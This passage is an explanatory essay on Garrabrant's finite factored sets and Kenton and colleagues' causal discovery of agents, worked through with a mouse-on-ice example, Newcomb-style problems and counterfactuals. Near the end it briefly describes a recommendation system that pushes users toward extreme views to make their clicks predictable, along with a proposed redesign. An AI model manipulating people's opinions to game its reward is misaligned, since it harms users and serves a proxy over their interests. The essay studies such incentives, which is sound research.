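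3. Choice and position together determine the slip, so by the same argument the whole history of slip lies inside the history of position.
4. Slip is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of position but not in the history of choice, so choice comes strictly before position.

One model that agrees with the database is the four worlds with choice and slip as factors. The other ways of factoring the four worlds do not agree with it. If the factors were position and slip, for example, choice would depend on both, so it would share a factor with slip. Further entries can rule out more models, but they cannot overturn the conclusion as long as some model remains.

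Garrabrant's second example has three bits, the third of which records whether the mouse eats. The observer now finds that choice and slip are each dependent on eating, but independent of it once position is known. The mouse also sometimes eats and sometimes goes hungry in the same position. It follows that choice comes before position, and position before eating. The second part holds because the factors in the history of position affect eating only through position, so when every factor outside that history is fixed, eating depends only on position. Since choice and eating are dependent, there is some setting of those fixed factors for which the mouse eats on one side and not on the other. Any factor that can change the mouse's position can therefore also change whether it eats, so the history of eating contains the history of position. It also contains at least one other factor, because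 position alone does not determine whether the mouse eats.

Garrabrant shows that such a database is consistent by building a model with twelve elements. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, a reader suggested a simpler model whose third factor records whether the second and third bits are equal. For the mouse, these bits are equal if it eats on the right or goes hungry on the left, which happens exactly when the cheese is on the right. The reader's model therefore has choice, slip and cheese as its factors, like the first model of the eight worlds.

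A causal graph gives the same order for the two variables as the factored set does if someone adds slip to the list of variables. Choice and slip are independent, and each depends on position with or without conditioning on the other, so the arrows must meet in a collider at position. The factored set has the advantage that nobody has to think of slip beforehand. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that uses independences between functions of variables to discover causes, although it covers only two binary variables.

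### A factor for each response

To compare the two theories directly, Garrabrant and colleagues turn any causal graph into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for each combination of values of its direct causes, and that factor fixes how the variable responds to the combination. The graph choice → position gives three factors:

- the mouse's choice;
- the side it ends up on if it chooses right;
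- the side it ends up on if it chooses left.

Each factor has two values, so there are eight hidden combinations. The mouse's position is given by its response to the choice it actually made. The other response doesn't affect what the observer sees. In the example, the mouse chooses right with probability 0.6. Its response to choosing right is to end up on the right with probability 0.75, and its response to choosing left is to end up there with probability 0.25.

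The longer graph choice → position → utility adds two factors, one for whether the mouse gets the cheese if it is on the right and one for whether it does if it is on the left. The history of choice then has one factor, the history of position has three, and the history of utility has all five. In general, one variable in the graph comes strictly before another in structural time exactly when it is an ancestor of the other. The graph's d-separations also match the structural independences among its variables. So every distribution with a graph as its perfect map also has a factored space model as a perfect map, but the reverse is false.

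In the space with three factors, whether the mouse slips depends on all three, so slip shares a factor with choice. The two are independent only if the mouse slips equally often in both directions. Someone using the graph can treat the equal rates, both 0.25, as a coincidence, which the faithfulness condition does not rule out because slip is not a node. In Garrabrant's method, the equality is instead evidence that a single source of randomness makes the mouse slip whichever way it goes, and the inference about the mouse depends on reading it this way.

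That conclusion is reasonable if the ice is level. If the ice slopes, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.3 when it heads right and 0.2 when it heads left, choice and slip are dependent. The choice still comes first, but the proof no longer applies. A reader of Garrabrant's talk raised a similar objection, using the example of whether a person has a car on Monday and on Tuesday. If people without a car are more likely to get one than people with a car are to lose it, having a car on Monday is not independent of whether the two days match. Garrabrant replied that the independence implies an order, but the converse does not hold.

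It may be possible to infer an order without any independences. The two probabilities for choice and slip determine the whole table of probabilities for the mouse's choices and positions, while an arbitrary table with four entries has three free numbers. The tables that come from choice and slip therefore form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of possible tables. Garrabrant points out that the possible tables are restricted in the same way whenever n factors with two values each produce more than n + 1 observed worlds. In principle, the shape of the surface could provide evidence about the factors even when no two variables of interest are independent. He leaves this as a direction for research.

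### Fair coins and fixed habits

Inferring orthogonality from statistical independence assumes a form of faithfulness, namely that choice and slip are not independent by chance. Two calculations that are not in Garrabrant's papers show what happens when this assumption fails or when the data vary too little.

First, suppose the mouse chooses by tossing a fair coin:

| | Ends up right | Ends up left |
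|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Chooses left | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Swapping choice and position leaves the table unchanged, so no method that uses only these numbers can determine which comes first. Slip is now independent of position as well as of choice. If the database contains only the independence of choice and slip, the proof puts choice first, but if it contains only the independence of position and slip, the same proof puts position first. If it contains both, no model fits, for the same reason that position, cheese and success could not all be pairwise orthogonal when the four worlds were equally likely.

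A slight preference for one side restores the order in theory, but detecting that order may take a lot of data. If the mouse chooses right with probability 0.51, the probability of a slip is about 0.243 when it is on the right and 0.258 when it is on the left. It would take about 13,000 runs for this difference to be twice its standard error. If the mouse chooses right with probability 0.6, about 130 runs are enough.

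Exactly even odds are also easy to produce by accident. Suppose a researcher records whether each person is taller than the median height and whether each person is older than the median age. Each variable is true of half the people, so whether the two answers match is independent of each variable, however height and age are related. A reader gave this example in the discussion of Garrabrant's talk. Garrabrant assumes that probabilities are in "general position", free of special balances, and splitting the data at the median breaks that assumption. An animal that randomises evenly to escape a predator also breaks it.

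The second calculation is for a mouse that always chooses right. It ends up on the right with probability 0.75 and on the left with probability 0.25, and the row for choosing left contains only zeros. Choice is now constant and therefore independent of every variable, including itself, so its history is empty in every model that fits the data. The proof still shows that choice comes strictly before position, since no step requires choice to vary. But this conclusion is uninformative, because every constant comes before position by the same standard.

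The data therefore contain no evidence of a choice, since a clockwork toy that can only go right would produce the same table on the same ice. This seriously limits their use for locating the boundary between agent and environment, because a mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds also always goes right. To find out whether the mouse would ever do otherwise, we have to change its situation, for example by moving the cheese.

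### Grue and bleen

All partitions start with the same status in a factored set, so one can also ask which of them are natural concepts. Garrabrant approaches this question with a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the digit and colour chosen independently. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1.

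Colour and digit seem like better concepts than grue and bleen, but logic alone does not explain why. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "blue" as "bleen if it is a 0 and grue if it is a 1". That definition is as simple as our definition of "bleen".

Probabilities can show which variables come first. Suppose a symbol is blue with probability 0.6 and is a 0 with probability 0.75. Colour and digit are independent, but digit and bleenness are not, because 82% of bleen symbols are 0s and only 67% of grue ones are. These are the numbers from the mouse example in another form, and the same proof shows that colour comes before bleenness. By symmetry, digit does too. Garrabrant describes colour and digit as more primitive and bleenness as derived, and suggests that being primitive is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world.

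As before, the test doesn't work if blue and green are equally likely. Digit is then independent of both colour and bleenness, so nothing in the probabilities favours colour over bleenness.

The mouse example also gives a reason to doubt that primitive concepts are always better. The mouse's position has the same form as "bleen", since being on the right means either choosing right and gripping or choosing left and slipping. Yet position is the most useful variable in the example, because once we know it, the mouse's choice and whether it slipped don't help us predict whether it eats. Garrabrant proposes a different standard for abstractions, under which a simple variable is a good summary of a detailed one if, given the simple variable, the detailed one is independent of everything the agent cares about. Position meets this standard for a mouse that cares only about cheese. Structural time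 shows that position is derived, but not whether it is a useful concept.

### Computing the order

Neither of the two main papers reports a practical method based on these proofs. Garrabrant does not know whether the basic problem is decidable, that is, whether a program could always determine if a given order follows from a given orthogonality database. One could check every model up to some size, but a model can have any number of hidden elements. The check would settle the question only with a proof that larger models never produce different orders, and no such bound is known.

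Without a bound, a search through the models can only give negative answers, by finding a model that fits the database but lacks the proposed order. For positive answers, one could search through proofs like the one about choice and position. Garrabrant calls both methods naive and does not know whether the proof search can be made efficient.

The size of the database is also a problem, because a complete one has an entry for every triple of partitions. That makes 3,375 triples for four worlds and about 71 billion for the eight in the mouse example. Sixteen worlds have more than ten billion partitions, and far more triples. The proofs above used only a few entries, so a practical method would have to find the relevant ones without listing the rest. Causal graphs avoid this problem because somebody has already chosen a short list of variables.

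Garrabrant also considers filtered data. For example, if an observer sees only the mice that found cheese, some elements of the model correspond to no observation. He would leave the function from the model to the observed worlds undefined for those elements. More models then fit the same data, so fewer orders follow from the data.

### What a variable is

In the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant told Filan that his real disagreement with Pearl was something like "variable non-realism". In Garrabrant's framework, a variable is only a partition, so it is just the information it carries. Two variables that always carry the same information are therefore the same variable and have the same place in time.

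Causal graphs can distinguish variables that factored sets treat as identical. Suppose a camera records which way the mouse chooses and always displays the choice correctly on a screen. A causal graph has one arrow from choice to position and another from choice to screen, so the choice comes before the position but the screen does not. This matches the effects of intervening, since painting over the screen does not move the mouse. In a factored set, the choice and the picture on the screen are the same partition, so if one comes before the position, the other does too.

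A reader objected to calling the relation "time" for a similar reason. Suppose Alice knows the numbers in three envelopes, and Bob knows those three and seven more. They may each have opened the envelopes themselves, Alice may have told Bob her three numbers, or Bob may have told Alice three of his. In every case, what Alice knows comes strictly before what Bob knows, even if she learned it from him. The reader concluded that "before" means only that a variable depends on fewer basic facts. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that the name "structural time" is philosophically justified, but they don't give the argument in their paper.

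Part of the difference returns if communication is unreliable. If the camera sometimes fails, and the failure is a factor, the picture on the screen depends on the choice and the camera, while the position depends on the choice and the slip, so neither comes before the other. Similarly, if a message between Alice and Bob may be garbled, the garbling adds a factor to what the receiver believes but not to what the sender knows. Alice's beliefs therefore still come before Bob's if she sends the message, but no longer do if he sends it. A factored set can distinguish a cause from a copy of it only if the copy can be wrong.

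## What finite factored sets say about agents

A Cartesian frame gives a factored set whose elements are all pairs of an option and a state of the environment. One factor records the option and the other the state, and the frame's outcome function sends each pair to a world. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant observes that any two-factor model of a set of worlds is in effect a Cartesian frame over those worlds. The only difference is that nothing marks one factor as the agent and the other as the environment.

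For the mouse on the ice, one factor has two parts (the directions) and the other has four (grip or slip, with the cheese on either side). The mouse's table and its transpose are different frames, but they give the same factored set because a collection of factors has no rows or columns. An agent with a single option, such as a rock, has no factor, since a factor needs at least two parts.

A multiplicative subagent, one member of a team, needs three factors. If the factors are choice, slip and cheese, the mouse is the choice, and the mouse together with the ice is the pair of choice and slip. Drawing a boundary now means assigning some factors to the agent and the rest to the environment, and there are six ways to do this if neither side can be empty. When the ice was counted as part of the mouse, frames left open whether the cheese stays put when the slip changes. In a factored set it does,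 because each factor can change while the others stay the same.

Garrabrant thinks that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that frames mostly fail to. However, factored sets lack the built-in "agent" label that frames have, so the modeller has to add it by hand.

In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant also extended the idea of a subagent to variables that are not factors. Let W be a variable that records everything somebody cares about. Then C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D. He pictures a team whose members talk among themselves but affect the world only through an official channel. Once we know what the team did, learning a member's contribution gives us no more information about the result. If W is whether the mouse eats, then the mouse's choice is a subagent of its position, but so is the slip, for the same reason. The definition is also symmetric in C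 and W, so if W is the choice, then whether the mouse eats is a subagent of its position. Subagents of frames are not symmetric in this way, and Garrabrant acknowledged that the translation may have lost something.

### What an agent can take for granted

Garrabrant's new definition of observation also starts from variables. Let A be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, W a variable that records what the agent cares about, and E an event. A observes E with respect to W if:

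- A is orthogonal to whether E happens;
- given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The two conditions guarantee that the agent can safely assume E when it decides, because its choice has no effect on whether E happens, and if E does not happen, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. An agent can meet both conditions without seeing anything, and E need not be true.

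Suppose the left-hand square is behind glass, so the mouse can eat only on the right. It cannot smell, and it cares only about eating. If the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes hungry whatever it does. It can therefore choose as if the cheese were on the right, and by the definition it observes that the cheese is on the right, even when the cheese is on the left. Without the glass, the mouse's choice also matters when the cheese is on the left, so it no longer observes that the cheese is on the right.

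### Two problems about predictors

Garrabrant applies the definition to two thought experiments in which an agent seems to know a fact but does badly by relying on it. Both are variants of Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers an agent a small box and a large box. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

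In the transparent version, which Garrabrant takes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the agent can see into the boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it expects that the agent would leave the small box after seeing the large one full. If the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box and $1,000 in the small one, taking both looks better by $1,000. But an agent that reasons like this almost never sees the large box full, and usually gets $1,000.

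To model the problem, let A be the agent's policy for when the large box is full, and let the agent take both boxes whenever the large box is empty. The box's contents depend on the policy, so the two share a factor, and A is not orthogonal to whether the box is full. The agent therefore does not observe that the box is full. The definition's other condition holds, because an agent that finds the large box empty gets $1,000 under either policy. Cartesian frames give the same result if the predictor never errs, because the agent's policy then controls whether the box is full, and no agent can observe what it controls.

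Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, fails the definition in the opposite way. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it expects the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

| | Heads | Tails |
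|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The agent's policy has no influence on the coin, so it is orthogonal to how the coin lands. But if the coin lands heads, the policy determines whether the agent gets $10,000. The agent therefore cannot safely assume tails, and does not observe it.

Neither result settles what the agent should do. Judged before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. A person who would refuse can accept this calculation and still deny that it matters once the coin has landed. Garrabrant's definition shows only that "I may ignore what happens after heads" does not follow from "the coin landed tails". He suggests that agents often make this inference as a simplification. An agent that sees heads might assume that its decision has no effect in the worlds where the coin shows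 tails. This may be only approximately true, but an agent inside its world has to work with approximations.

Requiring A to be orthogonal to E is also stricter than requiring that the choice cannot affect E, which is how Garrabrant explains the condition. In the earlier example, a cold night makes the ice slicker and the mouse hungrier. If hunger sways the mouse's choice, the choice and the slickness of the ice share a factor, the cold. The mouse then does not count as observing how slick the ice is, however well it sees it, even though its choice does nothing to the ice. A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it brings about, would make the same objection about Newcomb's problem. If the agent's character shapes both the prediction and the act, the act shares a factor with the contents of the box without affecting them.

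### The mouse that smells the cheese

Identifying the agent with how it would respond to each situation, rather than with what it actually does, often avoids this trouble. Garrabrant's definition of observing a variable is designed for such agents. A observes a variable X with respect to W if A is orthogonal to X and A can be split into components, one for each value of X. Together the components must carry the same information as A, and each must be orthogonal to W whenever X does not have that component's value. Garrabrant describes the components roughly as subagents, each observing a different value of X.

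Let the mouse smell the cheese before it chooses. As in the conversion of causal graphs, give the choice one factor for each value of its cause:

- the direction the mouse takes if the cheese is on the right;
- the direction it takes if the cheese is on the left.

The side of the cheese and the slip are two more factors. The direction that the mouse actually takes depends on the side of the cheese, so it is not orthogonal to that side and cannot be A. The pair of response factors can be A. It is orthogonal to the side of the cheese, and its four values match the four rows of this mouse's frame: always right, always left, towards the cheese and away from it. If the cheese is on the left, the response to cheese on the right is unused, so that response is orthogonal to where the mouse and the cheese end up. The same holds with the sides swapped. The pair therefore observes the side of the cheese,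 as the agent of the frame did.

This works only because the two responses are separate factors. If a single four-part factor held all four policies, each component would share that factor with the mouse's position, and the mouse would observe nothing. Translating the frame directly into two factors gives this form, so a frame whose agent observes the cheese can become a factored set whose agent does not, unless the modeller also splits the agent.

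The difference matters for a mouse with a single habit. Suppose its habit on each run is either to follow the smell or to avoid it, and the factors are this habit, the side of the cheese and the slip. Then no variable with more than one value observes the cheese. If the mouse follows the smell 90% of the time on each side, an observer who records the cheese and the direction gets the same frequencies from the habit as from two separate responses. In both cases, whether the mouse follows the smell is independent of the side of the cheese. Garrabrant's method of inference treats this independence as structural, which fits the model with the habit but not the one with separate responses. So for an animal that follows the smell equally often on both sides, the method favours a model in which the animal does not observe the cheese.

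Cartesian frames lead to the same conclusion about an agent whose only options are to approach and to avoid. In both theories, reliably pursuing one goal does not count as observing it, although many people would take such pursuit as the best evidence that an animal has noticed its food.

### Which counterfactuals have an answer

A decision-maker also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. One way to work this out is to use the chimera functions, which build hybrid worlds by changing some factors and leaving the others alone.

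Suppose the three-factor mouse that cannot smell chose right, gripped and found the cheese on the right. If it had chosen left, it would still have gripped, ended up on the left and gone hungry. If it had *ended up* on the left, it might have chosen left and gripped, or chosen right and slipped. Position is not a factor, and the factored set gives no basis for choosing between these two possibilities.

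Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. The choice is counterfactable, and so is the pair of choice and slip. Position is not counterfactable, because it has only two values and the factors in its history have four combinations of values.

Many everyday counterfactuals would fail this test, so he adds a weaker one. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in its history are together orthogonal to W. Position is counterfactable relative to eating, since a mouse on the left goes hungry in this case whether it walked there or slipped. But suppose that slipping bruises the mouse. Then there is no definite answer to whether it would have been bruised if it had ended up on the left, because that depends on how it got there. According to Garrabrant, some counterfactuals feel unclear because they are too coarse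 to specify all the effects of the change.

This agrees with the difference between putting the mouse on the left by hand and learning that it ended up there. The two lead to different conclusions about the mouse's choice but give the same chance of cheese.

Counterfactual questions about an embedded agent's act are harder to answer clearly. When the act is a factor, "what if I took the five dollars?" has an answer even if the agent is certain not to take them, because building a hybrid world involves no division by a probability of zero. But when the act results from a computation, its history includes everything that went into the computation. Consider an agent in Newcomb's problem that took only the large box and found it full. Suppose that its act depends on its disposition, which the predictor can read, and on occasional lapses, which the predictor cannot. Taking both boxes would have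 given the agent $1,001,000 if it did so through a lapse, but $1,000 if it did so by disposition. "What if I had taken both?" does not distinguish these cases, although the agent cares about the difference, so counterfactability shows where the dispute about Newcomb's problem lies but does not resolve it.

### Untying causal loops

Before Filan plays a move in Go, he thinks about what will follow. If his expectation is an abstract version of what will happen, it seems natural to draw arrows from the outcome to the expectation, from the expectation to the move, and from the move to the outcome. These arrows form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain.

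Garrabrant argues that the loop comes from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it. In MIRI's *Saving Time*, he proposes that the abstract version of the consequences comes before the choice, and the actual consequences come after it. Factored sets allow this order because a coarse variable is never later than a more detailed variable from which it can be computed. Any factors that determine the detailed variable also determine the coarse one, so the history of the coarse variable lies inside the history of the detailed one.

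For the mouse with a single habit, for example, the coarse variable could be whether the mouse will head for the cheese, and the detailed one could be a full record of the run, including which way the mouse goes, where it ends up and where the cheese is.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether it heads for the cheese | habit |
| Direction | habit, cheese |
| Full record of the run | habit, cheese, slip |

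The record determines whether the mouse headed for the cheese. But that fact comes strictly before the direction, and the direction comes strictly before the record, so the ordering has no loop.

This order is hard to represent in a graph. An arrow for "is computed from" would run from the detailed variable to the coarse one, but the example needs the opposite order. If we put the coarse variable first, we can still add a second copy of it downstream of the detailed variable, and Garrabrant asks what then stops us from swapping the copies. In a factored set, both copies are the same partition, which has only one place in time.

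Garrabrant also has harder cases in mind than the mouse, such as two programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, both find such a proof, and each one's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant would place an abstract proof of cooperation before the programs' actual computations.

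Garrabrant told Filan that Newcomb's problem is less circular than it looks. If the predictor is perfect and the agent cannot see its prediction, one variable, what the agent does, affects both how the boxes are filled and which ones the agent takes. This seems odd only because that variable comes before the filling of the boxes logically but after it in time. A real loop could arise when the agent can also simulate the predictor and see predictions of itself. Those predictions must be incomplete, because a full record of the agent's computation does not fit inside that computation, and an agent that saw an exact prediction could do the opposite.

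Filan pointed out that the proposal does not cover expectations that can be wrong. A mistaken expectation is not a function of what happens, so it is not a coarse version of what happens and may not come earlier. Garrabrant agreed. He replied that two copies of one algorithm can be related exactly, and that a high-level model may treat two calculators that way even though real ones sometimes break. But the mouse's most important expectation is that it will eat, and whether it eats depends on its habit and the slip. The slip is not in the history of the mouse's direction, so an exact forecast of eating does not come before the direction. A forecast that ignores slips can come first, but it is wrong a quarter of the time when the mouse follows the smell. It is also the same partition as the habit, and because a variable is only the information it carries, nothing in the factored set makes it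 a forecast *of eating*.

### The future and the past

Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency, in *Saving Time*, is that "agency is time travel". An agent models the consequences of its actions and picks an action because of them. In this sense the future affects the past, although the action physically happens before its consequences. A rock's final position, by contrast, is not why it rolls downhill.

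Finite factored sets made this definition harder for him to use. He told Filan that he felt somewhat more confused about how to define agents than before, because he had set out to find the real order of time, in which nothing travels backwards. He hoped instead for a system with several notions of time. Inside an agent, the fact that it is going to eat causes it to drive to the shop, while in physics the drive comes first. An agent might be something for which these orders disagree.

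Garrabrant had in mind conditional time, in which X comes before Y given an event if X's history given that event is contained in Y's. He defines this in a few lines of his paper and leaves open whether it has any philosophical importance. He called the link to agency a vague hope and gave no example, but the mouse can serve as one.

Position comes before eating for the mouse that cannot smell, but eating comes before position for the mouse with a single habit. Whether the second mouse eats depends on its habit and the slip, while where it ends up also depends on the cheese. Its direction and its eating have no order in general, because only the direction depends on the cheese and only the eating depends on the slip. But if the mouse does not slip, eating depends on the habit alone and comes strictly before the direction. Anyone watching would see the mouse set off first and eat later, so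 the order in the factored set disagrees with the order in time, as Garrabrant describes.

A magnet on a sledge shows the same reversal as the mouse. Suppose a second magnet is hidden on the left or the right, and the first faces it with either pole, so that the sledge is drawn towards it or pushed away. The pole replaces the mouse's habit, and the hidden magnet replaces the cheese. Whether the two magnets meet then comes before where the sledge ends up. The reversal shows that a result holds steady while the route to it varies, and magnets produce such results as well as agents. The reversal also disappears if the mouse has two separate response factors, which is the model in which it observes the cheese. In this example, no single factorization gives the mouse both marks of an agent, the reversal and observation.

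### A choice and a coin toss

The modeller has to name the partition A that represents the agent, because none of these definitions identifies it. Given A, the definitions determine what A observes and which of its alternatives make sense. In the factored set with choice, slip and cheese, swapping the choice and the slip leaves the history of position unchanged, so any test that uses only the factored set and the mouse's position must treat the mouse's choice and its slip on the ice alike.

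Requiring observation does not rule out non-agents either. Suppose a device replaces the mouse's brain, detects which side the cheese is on, and tosses a red coin if it is on the right or a blue coin if it is on the left. The result determines which way the mouse goes. The two coins are the response factors, and the pair observes the side of the cheese, although neither coin wants anything. Probabilities would not distinguish the coins from a mouse, because biased coins can match the frequencies of any mouse that responds independently on each side.

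Garrabrant does not regard this as a failure. He told Filan that it is useful to have definitions of subagents and observation that also apply to partitions nobody would call agents. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of how already identified agents relate to their worlds. Finite factored sets give a better account of time than Cartesian frames, but make no further progress on where an agent ends and its environment begins. Garrabrant also warns that his proposals about embedded agency are much more speculative than his theorems, and that some will very likely turn out to be dead ends.

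The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues returns to agents only in its closing discussion. They think a theory of causes across levels of abstraction may help us understand agents through the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as best described by its goals. They also mention describing agents as systems whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences, which is close to Garrabrant's 2021 definition. They speculate that the theory may help with systems that refer to themselves, such as language models whose summaries of their own thoughts influence those thoughts. The paper proves theorems about independence, but its main text doesn't define a goal or report any experiments.

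No later work appears to add goals to factored sets or test these definitions of agency on a real or simulated system. The Alignment Forum's collection *Finite Factored Sets* lists fifteen posts, mostly introductions, worked examples and extensions of the mathematics. Judging by their titles, none does either. This is weak evidence, but the collection would probably include a successful test if there were one.

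To tell the mouse from the coins, one would have to know whether the mouse responds as it does because of the consequences. If the cheese began to appear where the smell was not, a mouse that wants cheese would eventually stop following the smell, while the coins would fall as before. A factored set can include such changes as further factors, but none of Garrabrant's definitions requires them. A 2022 post on *Discovering Agents* links to MIRI's *Saving Time*. The paper returns to causal graphs and uses this kind of change as its test for an agent.

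## Causal discovery of agents: does the system adapt?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently. The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Even a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

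### Rules as variables

In an ordinary causal graph, the arrow from the mouse's choice D to its position X stands for a fixed rule, that the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75. Kenton and colleagues turn such rules into variables. Each ordinary variable V, which they call object-level, gets one mechanism variable Ṽ, which sets how V responds to its causes. The mouse's world has three:

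- X̃ sets the probability p that the mouse reaches the side it chose, normally 0.75;
- Ũ sets the probability q that the cheese is on the right, normally 0.9;
- D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, such as "go right".

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The way air temperature depends on altitude, for example, is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues instead allow arrows between mechanisms, and even loops, because two players' decision rules can each depend on the other. An arrow into D̃ means that the mouse's rule responds to how something else in the world works.

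An experimenter can intervene before or after an agent settles on its policy. For example, a mouse might go onto the ice every day and learn from earlier days. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for good, the mouse can find out and change its policy. This is a mechanism intervention, or pre-policy intervention. If the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then lifts it to the left-hand square once, the mouse has no chance to adapt. This is an object-level, or post-policy, intervention. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter has to let the learning settle and then watch many runs, strictly speaking infinitely many.

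### Drawing the arrows

The first algorithm builds a graph of all the variables, including the mechanisms. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets W to one value and then to another, and checks whether the probabilities of V change. If they change for any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws the arrow. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

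For a mouse that wants cheese, the advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice depends only on the sign of this product:

| Chance of cheese on the right | Chance of slipping | Chance of eating if it goes right | Chance of eating if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
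| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. Changing the slip rate from 0.25 to 0.75 also changes the rule, because the mouse now does best by heading left and slipping to the right, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. An experimenter who raised the slip rate only to 0.40 would have missed this arrow. No arrows run in the opposite direction, because training the mouse to go left affects neither the ice nor the cheese.

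We can also add the slip as a variable with its own mechanism. A factored set treated the choice and the slip alike, but moving the cheese distinguishes them. The mouse changes its rule, while the ice still makes it slip a quarter of the time. The same experiment rules out as agents the clockwork toy that always goes right and the coins that replaced the mouse's brain. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ runs against the order of events, which is choice, then position, then eating. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Garrabrant's remark about the future affecting the past.

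The algorithm then labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal, to separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if both of these hold:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything downstream;
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything downstream.

The experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects by changing the mechanisms of those effects, so that an agent can learn about the cut.

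In the mouse's graph, eating has no further effects, so the arrow Ũ → D̃ meets the first condition. For the second, suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square every day, whatever it chooses. Because its choice no longer matters, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so the arrow meets the second condition too and is terminal. The arrow X̃ → D̃ fails the first condition. If the experimenter feeds the mouse equally often on either side, it has no reason to respond to the slip rate, because it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

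### From arrows to agents and back

The second algorithm identifies the agents from the labelled graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities linked by a chain of terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, eating is a utility and position is a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues call the result a game graph.

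The third algorithm uses d-separation to translate a game graph back into a mechanism graph. For a decision D and another variable V, it considers a hypothetical extra cause of V. If this cause is not d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and what the agent observes before deciding, then the best rule for D depends on V's mechanism, and the algorithm draws Ṽ → D̃. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path leads from D to V without passing through another of those utilities.

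Suppose a mouse smells the cheese before choosing, and the side of the cheese is a separate variable with one arrow into the choice and another into eating. The algorithm draws no arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule, because an extra cause of the cheese's side can affect eating only through that side, which the mouse already knows. This makes sense, since "go towards the smell" is the best rule however often the cheese is on the right. The slip rate still matters, because a mouse that slipped three times out of four would do better to walk away from the smell.

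### What the theorems guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. If one links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, each connected cluster contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. Every agent chooses the rule with the highest expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
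3. An agent with several equally good rules picks among them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make each variable respond to its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The fourth assumption is that only decisions adapt for the sake of something downstream, which rules out false positives almost by definition. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds the agents in a world that already consists of agents and mechanisms with independent aims, but it cannot show that everything that adapts in this way should be called an agent.

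Two more theorems show that translating between game graphs and mechanism graphs can be reversed without changing the original graph. The first applies to game graphs that satisfy the assumptions. The second applies to mechanism graphs that come from such games, provided that every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal arrow. This condition is necessary because a game graph cannot show that a chance variable's mechanism depends on something.

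Real mice do not always choose the best rule. Under weaker assumptions, the method can still detect a decision if the list of variables includes something the agent cares about and the experimenter can change what is best for the agent in a way it can respond to. But the method may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

The first assumption can fail in ordinary cases. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a human and the two share a utility, so the second algorithm merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error, though in Garrabrant's theory the pair would count as an agent alongside its members. In another example, each of two agents affects the other's utility, and one of them affects its own utility only through the other's response. The method holds that response fixed during the test, so it misclassifies this agent's decision as a chance variable.

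### Two mistaken diagrams

A content-recommendation system may nudge people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021 Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and others suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In their graph, the recommended content affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions do not affect the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the redesigned system has no incentive to change opinions.

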